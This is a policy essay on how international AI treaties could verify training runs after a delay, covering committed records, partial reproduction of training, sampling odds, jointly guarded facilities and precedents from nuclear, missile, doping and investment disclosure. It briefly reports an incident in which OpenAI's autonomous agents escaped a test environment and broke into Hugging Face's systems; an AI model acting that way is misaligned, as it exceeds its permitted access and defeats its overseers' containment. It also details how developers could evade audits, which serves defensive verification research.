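A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the inspector received the hash, but the record may have been false from the start. A developer that writes "40 trillion" in its log while training on 45 trillion tokens could still open a valid commitment a year later. Carlini and colleagues note that the files behind their own commitments "could be empty". *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a similar ledger for training, also warns that checking the ledger does not verify that the training was carried out correctly.

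Still, the commitment forces the developer to choose its lie before it knows which pages the inspector will choose or what other evidence will turn up. The false token count must be consistent with the chip hours and saved model states that the developer committed to at the time, and rerunning part of the training may expose a mismatch. Agreement among the developer's own files is weaker evidence than agreement with something the developer does not control, such as a power meter or a network tap.

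Omissions are harder to detect than changes, because a tree of declared runs doesn't show whether a run is missing. A developer might also commit to several versions of the same record and later open whichever suited it. An agreement could prevent this by allowing one numbered series of commitments for each data center and requiring the developer to account for every number. Under a similar rule from Liu and Sharma, the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

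Anthropic's ledger is more lenient. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company may withdraw a commitment, for instance because someone had already reported the flaw. If it withdraws one before revealing the entry's contents, the public sees only the hash and the date. This rule is reasonable for bug reports, but in a treaty it would let a developer withdraw the only record showing a violation.

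### Who keeps the records

Hashes are small and reveal little if the developer makes them properly, so the inspector, the rival state and the public can all keep copies. The hashed records are large and secret. Under the proposals by Cankaya et al. and Jin et al., the inspected party keeps these records, which protects its secrets but also lets it lose or destroy the evidence.

Saved model states are cheap enough to store that cost is a poor excuse for losing them. Suppose each weight takes 12 bytes, four for the weight and eight for two running averages used in training. One saved state of the model with 400 billion weights would then take up 4.8 terabytes. Saving one every hour for 100 days would take 11.5 petabytes, or about €206,000 of disks at the price that Cankaya and colleagues use. A second copy at another site would cost the same. The hashes of all 2,400 states would fit in 77 kilobytes.

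*SciCheck* (2026) saves space by choosing early what to check. The trainer commits to a group of saved states, and random numbers generated afterwards select a few segments for checking. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. A treaty could use the same method and still delay the inspection, but nobody could check the deleted segments if suspicions arose later. At these storage prices, it seems better to keep everything until the audit is over.

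The developer could also encrypt a copy and leave it with the inspectorate, keeping only the key. The record would then survive a fire at the developer's site, because the key is small enough to back up in many places. The developer could still refuse to hand over the key. To prevent that, it could divide the key among five trustees so that any three could open the record together. But three trustees could also open it too early, and if all five answered to governments, a developer might consider this little better than immediate disclosure.

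### What a refusal should count as

If refusing to open a record brings a lighter penalty than a proven violation, a violator who expects the record to prove its guilt will refuse. The simplest rule is to treat a refusal as a violation. In Philippe and colleagues' scheme, an undeclared site leads to a special inspection instead, but a nuclear facility is usually still there when the inspectors arrive. A finished training run may leave almost nothing to inspect once its logs and saved states are gone, so an AI agreement should treat a refusal more seriously.

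Honest developers lose files too, but if an agreement forgave a fixed amount of loss, a violator could use that allowance to hide something. For a limit on computation, the parties could instead assume that any chip-hours the developer cannot account for went into the declared run. They would then not have to decide whether a loss was an accident. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the declared run took 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the developer cannot show what its chips did for another three million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, those hours add 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to just over the limit, so the developer fails. If it had lost the records of only one million chip-hours, it would pass.

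A ban on certain data allows no such calculation, because a single missing file could contain all of the banned material. The developer would have to keep a spare copy of every file or accept that losing one counts as a failure. The inspector could reduce the risk by asking for a few harmless pages each month to confirm that the developer still had the records and its random numbers.

A state may sometimes forbid a company to open its records, for example because the armed forces have started to use the model. The agreement would need to hold the state responsible for that refusal, because the company could not overrule it and the rival would still not know whether the training run had complied.

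## What can an audit months later establish?

When a developer opens its committed records, an inspector can tell whether anyone has altered them since the commitment, but not whether they were accurate when committed. The most direct test of their accuracy is to repeat part of the training and see whether it gives the recorded result. If it does, the inspector has good evidence of which code and data produced the model, and can check them against the treaty's rules. The test can work months after the run ended if the developer has kept everything needed to repeat that part of the training.

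### Repeating part of a run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of this audit for AI treaties. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and developers would keep a transcript of every large training run. An inspector could later collect some of the snapshots and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly gather a large number of chips.

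The transcript contains the code, the settings, the data in the order the developer used it, and saved states of the model. Training can resume from any saved state, so the inspector can repeat a short segment instead of the whole run. In the earlier example, the developer says it trained a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens in 100 days. If it saved the model's state every hour, the run has 2,400 segments.

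The two sides must first pick some segments at random, after the developer has committed to its records. If they picked earlier, the developer could falsify only the segments it knew nobody would check. In *OVIG*, the choice depends on the commitments and on a public random number released after they are made. The developer then reveals the saved states at the start and end of each chosen segment, with the code and data for the hour between them. The inspector checks these files against the commitments, loads the first state, repeats the hour of training and compares the result with the second state.

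The inspector should also check both ends of the run. If the first state doesn't match the declared starting model, the developer may have begun with a model it had already trained for months off the record. If the last state doesn't match the model in use, the developer may have submitted a compliant run and deployed a different model.

Repeating a segment is slow without a large data center. A one-hour segment of this run takes 4 × 10²² operations. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 1,000 chips would need about 28 hours to repeat it and nearly seven weeks to repeat 40 such segments.

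### Why the results differ slightly

Even an honest repeat of a training run seldom gives exactly the same weights, because chips round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Different chips and software add thousands of numbers in different orders. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can build up.

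An inspector could avoid the problem by having the developer record every rounding decision, then following that record in the repeat. *OVIG* calculates that, for its test case, this would add 4.75 times as much computation as its own method and require more than 1,000 times as much storage. Its method instead allows small differences within limits set before the run begins.

To set the limits, the researchers train honestly for a short time and repeat that training on different chips, using ten types from Nvidia and AMD. At the end of each segment, they calculate the gradient, which is the correction that training would make next to each weight, from both the recorded weights and the repeated ones. They find the largest difference between the two gradients for each weight and sort these differences by size. This gives one limit for the median difference, another for the 90th percentile,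 and so on, and they triple all of them for safety. A segment fails if it exceeds any limit. With only one limit on the overall difference, a developer could hide a large change to a few weights among millions of unchanged ones.

Even before they were tripled, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the 3,000 honest steps in each test. The tripled limits caused no false rejections when the researchers switched between three types of chip. The tripled limits performed worst when the training data changed, wrongly rejecting 1.1% of honest segments in one case.

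The researchers then tested several ways of cheating, such as skipping a tenth of the data in each step or using less precise arithmetic. They cheated in 200 of every 1,000 segments. Repeating all 1,000 segments exposed every instance of cheating without rejecting any honest segment.

In a harder test, the cheat knew the limits and tried to stay within them while training the model to give particular wrong answers. The attack changed 86 of 100 targeted predictions by Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, when there was no check, and none when the cheat had to stay within the limits. Ordinary performance tests are a poor substitute for repeating the training. In one trial with an image classifier, the attack changed all ten targeted predictions but reduced overall accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

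These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. Most of the language-model tests trained only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, and training the model in the treaty example would involve 16,000 times as many. The researchers measured the overhead on a gaming graphics card, whereas a frontier run spreads each step over thousands of chips. They also warn that the limits may not hold after a substantial change to the model, training method, software or hardware. An inspector would therefore need new limits for each kind of frontier run, and would have to make sure that the developer had not influenced them by supplying unusually noisy examples.

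### How many segments to check

Let f be the share of records that are false and k the number that the inspector checks. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues apply this formula to their hashed records of network traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, an inspector who checks 3,200 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is almost the same for any archive with many more than 3,200 records.

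The formula assumes that a check always recognizes a false record and never rejects a true one. This is nearly correct when the inspector compares hashes, but not when the inspector repeats training. If rounding makes 0.1% of honest segments fail, there is also a 96% chance that 3,200 checks of a completely honest developer will produce at least one failure. One failed segment therefore cannot prove a violation. The inspector could repeat it with the same type of chip and software the developer used, which should reduce a difference caused by rounding but not one caused by a false record.

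A bigger weakness is that a violator may need very few false records. Suppose the developer in the example actually trained for 2,700 hours on 45 trillion tokens, which would exceed the sample limit of 10²⁶ operations. It could replace 301 consecutive segments of the transcript with a single false one that claims to lead from the state before the gap to the state after it. The transcript would then have the expected 2,400 segments, all but one of them genuine. An inspector who repeated 120 segments would have only a 5% chance of choosing the false one.

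Hourly commitments would make this trick much harder, because the developer would already have committed to something for each of the extra 300 hours and would have to explain the power it used. The inspector could also calculate how far the weights moved in every segment, which takes much less computation than repeating the training. The false segment would probably stand out because it contains 301 hours of change. The inspector should therefore repeat the most suspicious segments as well as a random sample.

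A small amount of banned data would leave fewer clues. At this run's average speed, the developer could train on 400 million tokens of dangerous biological text in less than a minute and a half. If it left them out of its records, the record of only one of the 2,400 segments would be false, and the weights might not have moved unusually far. Searching the declared dataset would not find the text. The inspector would have to repeat 96% of the run to have a 96% chance of catching the violation by random checks.

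*OVIG* addresses low odds of detection by requiring a deposit, which a contractor loses if it fails an audit. In the researchers' cost example, checking 5% of the segments requires a deposit of about $493, and checking 1% requires about $2,436. The deposit has to exceed what the contractor could gain by cheating. It is hard to think of a deposit large enough to deter a state that could gain a military advantage.

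### Checking the rules

Once the inspector trusts the transcript, it can calculate the total computation and search the dataset for banned material. But a genuine transcript can still hide a violation. A developer could train one model on banned material, have it write new text on the same subject, and train a second model on that text. Repeating the second run would give the same result as the transcript, and a search for the banned documents would find no match. To detect this, the inspector would also have to audit the model that wrote the text.

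A developer could also deceive an inspector with code and data made specifically to pass a partial repeat, and Baker and colleagues list detecting these as an unsolved problem. They also point out that proving a developer followed a technical rule does not show that the rule reduces the danger it was meant to address.

### A facility that both sides trust

The audits described so far require the inspector to see the code and data, which *OVIG* does not keep private during an audit. A rival state would therefore have to wait until disclosure to do the audit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check sooner. The two sides would build a special data center together, perhaps in a neutral country, and both would inspect and guard it. Normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

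The developer would send its records there in encrypted form. Both sides would review the checking program before it ran. The program would compare the records with the earlier commitments, repeat segments of the training, test the data and report only whether the developer had complied. The inspector could keep some of its tests secret so that the developer couldn't prepare for them.

Such a facility would be much smaller than the developer's own data center, so it might not be able to repeat a whole hour of a frontier run in reasonable time. Jin and colleagues offer a possible solution for fine-tuning, which is to divide the calculation by layers of the model as well as by training steps, and save the values that pass between the parts. A checker can then repeat, for instance, four layers over three steps without loading the rest of the model. Frontier developers would have to save far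 more intermediate results to use this method.

Harack and colleagues suggest that if an automated check gives an unclear answer, human assessors could look at selected records inside the facility and send out a single yes or no for each judgment. Because the assessors' memories can't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, they might have to accept a ban on working for any state or leading AI company for some years. This would act as a disclosure delay for whatever they remembered. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, although Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

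Nobody yet knows whether the facility can be made secure enough. Harack and colleagues say that construction could start immediately, but that some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Each side would also worry about what would happen if the host country seized the building, so both might want the power to erase or destroy the computers inside. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-center computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also say that small, mutually secured computing clusters still need to be built.

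If the facility worked, an audit could begin soon after training ended, while the details were still secret. Delayed disclosure would still help check the facility itself. Once the records had lost most of their value, the rival state's own experts could repeat some of the same segments and see whether they got the same result. This combination is an inference from the proposals, and it would help only with records that both sides eventually agreed to disclose.

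### What human auditors can find out

When a question is too broad for a program to answer by repeating a calculation, people have to study documents and interview staff. What they can establish depends on the access the developer allows. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a tightly restricted case, the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A rival state would have little reason to accept a clean result from an inspection with those restrictions.

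Goyal and colleagues also tested whether more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's poor access to a model. More queries and computation helped more than access to the model's internal calculations when the auditor was measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access was decisive when the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. The test used 1,500 small classifiers, so it is only suggestive for frontier models. Still, a treaty inspector has to consider that the developer may be lying, and extra time and chips seem least able to replace access for detecting this kind of deception.

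*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to see training processes, how computing power is allocated and internal decisions, and to interview staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best that auditors achieve today, and only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An agreement between rivals would presumably need the fourth, or something close to it.

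They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. Such changes matter less for findings about the past. If an auditor establishes that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, that remains true after the developer releases a new model, but a finding that the developer's current safeguards work may be out of date before it is published. Late audits are therefore better suited to checking limits on training than rules about how a developer runs its models.

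### Evidence that lasts and evidence that fades

A delay affects each kind of evidence differently. The table draws on these proposals, but the measures in the last column are partly inferences.

| Evidence | What happens during a delay | How to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Committed records | They stay usable if the developer keeps the files and random numbers | Require storage until the audit is over |
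| Saved models | Inspectors can still run and test them | Keep the software needed to run them |
| Limits for comparing repeated training | They may not fit newer chips or software | Set them at the time and keep some of the original chips |
| Weight snapshots on chips | They disappear if the chip fails or the owner scraps it | Collect them regularly |
| Power readings and chip counts | Nobody can measure them again | Record and commit them at the time |
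| Ordinary logs and messages | Staff or automatic systems may delete them | Commit to a list of what the developer must keep |
| Staff memory | People forget details or leave | Interview staff early and seal their statements |

Saved models can become more informative over time, because inspectors can apply tests that did not exist during training, much as sports authorities re-test athletes' stored samples. A model that seemed unable to help with a biological weapon might turn out to have that ability under better questioning. This only works if the developer keeps the model itself, not just a record of its old test scores.

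Replaced hardware is a more immediate problem for repeating the training. If a data center changes its chips during a one-year delay, the inspector may have to repeat the run on a newer type that rounds differently. Keeping a few racks of the old chips would cost little and avoid this problem, and they could also help settle disputes about failed segments. A new software version can also change the rounding on the same chip by adding numbers in a different order.

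Staff may know things that were never recorded. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programs as verification methods, and note that both depend on how well accomplices keep quiet. An engineer questioned a year later may have forgotten why a job restarted one night, or may more plausibly pretend to have forgotten. But someone who has left the company may be more willing to talk. An inspector could interview people soon after the training run and again after disclosure, when the records would show which of their earlier answers were wrong.

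### Runs missing from the record

All these checks start with a list of training runs that the developer supplies. In the sampling formula, f is the share of records on that list that are false. If the developer leaves a run off the list, there are no records of it to sample, so an inspector could reproduce every declared segment and still miss that run.

Shavit's chip snapshots are meant to close part of this gap. The inspector chooses chips instead of declared runs, and the developer has to match each chip's snapshots to a transcript. If a secret run used 10% of a data center's chips, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The method fails if those chips saved no snapshots during the secret run, or if the owner replaced them before the inspection. The inspector also needs a complete list of chips to choose from.

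Baker and colleagues separate finding undeclared chips from accounting for the work done in known data centers, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it outside the scope of their design. Harack and colleagues suggest looking for undeclared sites using satellite images, intelligence and electricity grid records. A large data center is difficult to hide because it uses so much power, but they assume developers will be able to spread training over several smaller sites with little loss of efficiency.

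Auditors can also learn little from power use about what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognize AI training in cooperative data centers with 95% accuracy, using measurements such as power and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing, such as climate modeling, as AI training.

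According to Ansari, as of April 2026 the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical method of checking that developers had disclosed all the relevant training runs. A treaty would have to start by registering chips and data centers, because if an inspector learns of a secret site a year later, the owner may already have moved the chips and will have made no commitments for the inspector to open.

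## What do other fields show about delayed checks?

Weapons inspectors, sports authorities and financial regulators have all had to decide how long checks can be delayed. The closest precedent for an AI treaty is a proposal for counting nuclear material, but no state has tried it. Three working arrangements provide evidence of results: the exchange of missile-test data under the New START treaty, the re-testing of stored Olympic samples, and the delayed publication of large American investors' holdings.

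### Counting nuclear material without opening the weapons

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials in nuclear weapons, are hard to make and last for thousands of years. Diplomats have long discussed a treaty to ban further production for weapons, but existing stocks complicate it. The world held about 1,800 tons in 2017, mostly in military hands. Inspectors would learn part of a warhead's design by weighing the material in it, and the location of the arsenal by visiting every warhead.

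Engineers have built measuring devices that hide such details. One kind shows the inspector only whether a container holds more than an agreed amount. This can help confirm that an object is plausibly a weapon, but inspectors cannot calculate a national stock from yes-or-no answers.

UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* (2017), by Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers, proposes to wait instead. It relies on the fact that a state probably knows how much material is in each of its weapons to the gram, even if its records of old factories and waste are poor. The arrangement would work as follows:

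1. The state declares all its fissile material. It gives an exact total for a closed segment, which contains its weapons, their components and anything else it cannot show.
2. Inspectors stay out of the closed segment. They check everything else, including every plant that could produce more material.
3. The state may remove material from the closed segment but may never add any.
4. When the state retires material from weapons, it converts it to a form that reveals nothing about their design. Inspectors then measure it.
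5. Once the closed segment is empty, inspectors enter it and compare the total removed with the original declaration.

If a state declared 100 tons at the start, inspectors would treat that figure as if they had measured it until they could measure what came out. If they then measured 103 tons, the declaration would have been three tons too low.

The delay has no fixed length and could last for decades. It ends when the material has no sensitive properties left, which according to Podvig and Rodgers happens when its disposal begins. The owner can remove these properties by melting down a component or mixing its plutonium with another batch. An AI developer has less control over when its training methods lose their value.

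A state could also hide details within a total. The United States has published a combined figure of 67.7 tons for the plutonium in its military's weapons and in the weapons and components at its Pantex plant. Nobody can work out from this figure how much plutonium an active weapon contains. A developer could likewise publish the total computation for all its training runs in a year. If the total was under 10²⁶ operations, no single run could have broken the sample treaty limit, but a higher total would not show whether one had.

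Since no state has adopted the arrangement, the evidence that it would work is indirect. Podvig (2016), in *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks*, conceded that the idea had not yet been shown to work in practice. The best precedents are efforts to account for past production. South Africa made about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and dismantled its few weapons before it admitted inspectors in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency found in 1993 that the declared amount matched the production records, but it took until 2010 to reach the broader conclusion that the country had no undeclared nuclear material. Canada handed over more than 300,000 pages about a much smaller program and waited five years for the same conclusion. The United States has produced over 1,000 times as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa.

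### How a state could cheat, and the replies

The most worrying way to cheat is to declare too little and keep the surplus in the closed segment. *Deferred Verification* (Glaser and Patton, 2018) calls this a "closed-segment hedge". Inspectors might not discover the surplus for decades, and it would matter more as other states disarmed. Suppose two rivals each declare 100 tons, and one secretly has 103. Its advantage is 3% at first. Once both have reduced their declared stocks to five tons, the cheat has eight, or 60% more than its rival.

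UNIDIR's main safeguard is to reconstruct how much fissile material the state has ever produced. If the records of its reactors and enrichment plants imply more material than it has declared or used, inspectors can ask where the rest went. But even honest accounts don't balance exactly. The United States has found 2.4 tons less plutonium than it should have according to its records. That is enough for 300 bombs at eight kilograms each, the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency uses in planning inspections. An inspector could hardly rule out a hidden stock from the accounts alone, though the discrepancy is not evidence of one.

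UNIDIR also argues that hiding material may bring no benefit, since inspectors would inevitably find it when they entered the closed segment. This is less convincing, because a state could refuse to let them in, or reveal its extra weapons once its rivals had few left. It could also move the surplus elsewhere before the final inspection and bring it back afterwards.

Glaser and Patton propose measures to make such movements harder to conceal. While the closed segment is still large, remote cameras could watch storage areas, and 40-ton concrete blocks could obstruct their entrances. When only a few sites and perhaps 1,000 kilograms remain, inspectors could control everything that crosses the perimeter. These measures could stop a state from removing its surplus, but they would not reveal a surplus left in place.

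Inspectors could look for physical traces of past production, a method called nuclear archaeology. Neutrons in a reactor change the impurities in its graphite, so samples can show how much plutonium the reactor made. Glaser and Patton put the likely uncertainty for North Korea's plutonium production at plus or minus three kilograms. They also mention cryptographic commitments, the basis of the treaty escrow that Philippe and colleagues later designed for North Korea. With these additions, they think the parties could largely deal with the hedge while reductions were still under way. That seems plausible for a small program whose reactors still exist, but much less certain for one with decades of poor records and demolished plants.

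UNIDIR also suggests an amnesty, so that a new government could correct a false declaration by an old one. Honest declarations can need correcting too. The United States first announced that it had produced 994 tons of highly enriched uranium, then corrected this to 1,045 tons after checking its accounts properly. An AI agreement would need a similar way to correct committed records while keeping the old versions, so that inspectors could see what had changed.

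Plutonium is the strongest case for deferred verification but the weakest comparison with AI. Nobody can copy plutonium, and inspectors watch every plant that can make it, so a ban on additions keeps the closed segment from growing. A developer can quickly copy a dataset or a set of weights and leave the original in place, so counting files cannot establish that no others exist.

Chip-hours are a better equivalent, because a known number of chips can supply only so many of them. However, computation leaves no material for an inspector to measure afterward. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with material that a state has used up or thrown away. The United States records to the gram the plutonium it buries at one waste site, but UNIDIR points out that nobody can verify the figure once the containers are underground. Nobody could verify a developer's past chip-hours either, unless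 a meter or other independent instrument had recorded them at the time.

### Missile-test data under New START

During a test flight, a long-range missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry. A rival that can read them learns about the missile's engines, guidance and how much it can carry. The United States and Russia nevertheless agreed to exchange some telemetry recordings under New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear forces from February 2011.

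The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, largely let the country conducting a test choose which launches to consider sharing data from. If it was willing to consider sharing data from a launch, it announced the radio frequencies beforehand and then could not encrypt the signal or otherwise block access to it. For every other launch, it could hide the data by any method. The exchange never included data from the reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads.

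Each year a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, decided how many launches to cover. Every decision from 2012 to 2019 was that each country would provide data on one launch from the previous calendar year, although the treaty allowed up to five. Under the rules that accompanied the Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), the recording began when the first-stage engine ignited and normally stopped at the command to release the warhead-dispensing stage or the first of the missile's other payloads.

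Both countries had to hand over their data at the same time, within 60 days of the commission's decision. In 2012 the commission decided on February 7, so the data were due by April 7. In 2018 it decided on April 19, so they were due by June 18. The deadline could therefore fall from three to almost 18 months after a test, depending on the year and the launch date.

This delay resulted from the annual timetable and probably did little to protect secrets, since a missile design stays in service for far longer than 18 months. The right to choose which launch to share data from protected secrets much better. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that criticized the arrangement in 2012, predicted that Russia would share data from its aging missiles and withhold data from tests of new ones.

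The earlier START treaty was far stricter. It required each side to provide recordings of all the telemetry broadcast during a flight test, with limited exceptions, according to an analysis posted by the Federation of American Scientists. START limited how much weight missiles could carry, and telemetry helped to check this. New START had no such limit, so the data served mainly to build confidence. An AI treaty could use a similar exchange to build confidence, but it could not check a limit on training by letting each developer choose which run to disclose, because a violator would choose a lawful one.

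The exchange also depended on the two countries continuing to cooperate. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a few months before data from 2022 launches would have been due. The United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported six months later that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

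No replacement has followed. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the United States did not try to negotiate one before the treaty ended. On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

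If a state leaves an agreement during a disclosure delay, the other party may never see its latest records. With a one-year delay and one training run ending each month, a state that withdrew could withhold the records of about 12 runs. Its rival would most want to check these runs, since a state planning to leave has good reason to start cheating shortly beforehand.

### Old samples and new tests

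Olympic authorities delay some checks because they expect better tests. Laboratories analyze athletes' samples during the Games and freeze what remains. The World Anti-Doping Code allowed eight years for bringing a case at the time of the 2008 and 2012 Games, and ten years from 2015. The delay keeps athletes from knowing which drugs laboratories will be able to detect before the deadline, but it doesn't protect any secret belonging to the athletes.

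Re-testing began soon after the 2008 Games in Beijing. By 2009 laboratories had a test for CERA, a drug that increases the number of red blood cells, and they found it in the stored samples of five athletes. One was Rashid Ramzi, who lost his gold medal in the 1,500 meters. The International Olympic Committee later started a much larger program with methods that could detect steroids for weeks after an athlete stopped taking them. By July 2016 it had re-tested 1,243 samples from Beijing and the 2012 Games in London, and 98 athletes had tested positive.

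That is roughly one positive athlete for every 13 samples, but this does not mean one athlete in 13 was doping. The committee focused on medalists and people who might compete in the next Games. The International Testing Agency, which completed the London program, counted 73 violations from re-testing. The committee withdrew 31 medals as a result.

These numbers show that late detection works, but they are poor evidence of deterrence, because nobody can count the athletes who stayed clean for fear of a future test. The London Games are some evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Dozens of athletes there took banned drugs even though they could have known that their samples would be stored and the Beijing cases of 2009 had been in the news. They may have thought that their drug would never be detectable, or cared more about winning in 2012 than about losing a medal in 2020.

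An anonymous survey supports the view that testing in general deterred too few people. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships with a method that hides each person's answer, and estimated that 44% had doped in the previous year (*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, 2018). But they did not ask about stored samples, and the survey took place before the mass re-testing of 2016. Seeing so many athletes caught since then may have frightened others more than the mere possibility of re-testing did. Measuring that effect would require data on comparable athletes whose samples were not stored, and no such data seem to exist.

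Inspectors could likewise run new tests on saved AI models. But sports authorities collect and store athletes' samples themselves, whereas most designs for AI leave the evidence with the developer. An inspectorate that held encrypted copies of saved models would come closer to the Olympic arrangement.

### Large investors' holdings after 45 days

In the United States, an investment manager with at least $100 million in certain publicly traded securities must list its holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Congress wanted the public to see what large institutions owned, and the delay gives managers some time to finish trading before others can copy them or buy ahead of them (front-running).

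The delay is longer for trades made earlier in the quarter. A share bought on March 31 is disclosed by May 15, within 45 days, but one bought on January 2 can stay secret for 133 days. Similarly, a disclosure delay counted from the end of a training run keeps details from early in the run secret for longest.

Several studies have measured whether the information is still valuable when it comes out. In *Imitation Is the Sincerest Form of Flattery* (2008), Gerald Martin and John Puthenpurackal calculated that someone who copied the share purchases of Berkshire Hathaway, the company led by Warren Buffett, in the month after their disclosure would have beaten the S&P 500 by more than ten percentage points a year between 1976 and 2006. Berkshire is an extreme case, chosen with hindsight. It often keeps shares for years, so a list of its holdings goes out of date slowly.

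Managers can ask the regulator to let them delay disclosing particular holdings. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal et al., 2013) found that these hidden shares performed unusually well for up to 12 months, so 45 days was too short a delay for the holdings that managers most wanted to hide. Managers also appear to know which holdings will stay worth hiding, which is encouraging for any scheme that sets different delays for different training details. However, they had to justify their requests, and would presumably have asked to hide much more otherwise.

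Disclosure seems to harm the funds too. Zhen Shi reported in *The Impact of Portfolio Disclosure on Hedge Fund Performance* (2017) that hedge funds did worse after they began filing the form, and that their returns became more like those of similar funds. Copying and front-running would produce both effects. Growth could also be partly responsible, because funds start filing when they have grown, and large funds often find it harder to beat the market. In any case, the harm has been tolerable, since large funds have continued to operate under the rule, which dates from the 1970s.

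AI developers might lose more from disclosure than fund managers do. A list of shares reveals what a manager bought but not the research behind the choice, whereas a full training record would reveal the method itself. When many investors buy the same share, its price rises, leaving less profit for later buyers, but a training method saves later developers as much computation as it saves the first ones to copy it.

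### Which differences matter for AI

The table compares the four cases with a delayed audit of AI training. The entries for AI are inferences from the proposals described earlier.

| Case | What the delay protects | Length of the delay | Who holds the evidence | What a late discovery can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred nuclear verification (untried) | Weapon designs and details of the arsenal | Years or decades, until material leaves weapons use | The inspected state | Much of it, if the state gives up the hidden material |
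| New START test data | Little, since the choice of launch protected more | About 3 to 18 months | The country that launched the missile | Nothing, since the data did not check a limit |
| Olympic re-testing | The authorities' future methods | Up to eight years, later ten | The authorities | The result and the medal |
| Form 13F | Trades in progress | 45 days from the end of the quarter | The investment manager | Little, since its main purpose is publicity |
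| Delayed audit of AI training | Training methods | Probably months, longer for some details | Usually the developer | Access to the model, if no copies remain, but not what it has already produced |

The most important difference is in the last column. If inspectors find a hidden ton of plutonium 20 years later, the state can still hand it over. That doesn't reverse any threats the state made in the meantime, but it can no longer use that plutonium to make new ones. The Olympic committee can give a cheat's gold medal to the athlete who came second, but the cheat may keep years of sponsorship money, and the rightful winner has missed the ceremony.

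A state that trained a forbidden model could agree to delete it, but inspectors would have no way to be sure it had deleted every copy. Even if they could be sure, the state would still have any software, weapon designs or research results the model had produced, and any other model it had trained on the forbidden model's answers.

Chips are the part of an AI program that most resembles fissile material. They are physical objects that inspectors can count, and a violator could be made to surrender them after a late audit. Losing them would slow the violator's next training run, but it could keep using the forbidden model on any chips it had left, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

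## How long can verification wait and still deter violations?

A late audit cannot undo what a forbidden model has already produced, so inspectors need to find a violation before the violator has gained much from it. Nuclear inspectors have worked to similar deadlines for decades, based on how quickly a state could make the parts of a bomb.

### The nuclear deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines conversion time as how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. Under the rule in the agency's 2001 glossary, the detection time, which is the longest acceptable gap between a diversion of material and its discovery, should roughly match the conversion time. The agency assumes that the state already has the secret factories it needs, has practiced on substitute materials and has made the weapon's other components.

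The agency uses three goals to decide how often to inspect.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | One month |
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural and low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

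The second and third goals equal the longest conversion time for their materials, but the first is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have finished bomb parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. It would still have to assemble the weapon, a step the conversion time doesn't include. Even so, nuclear inspection does not guarantee that inspectors will detect every violation in time.

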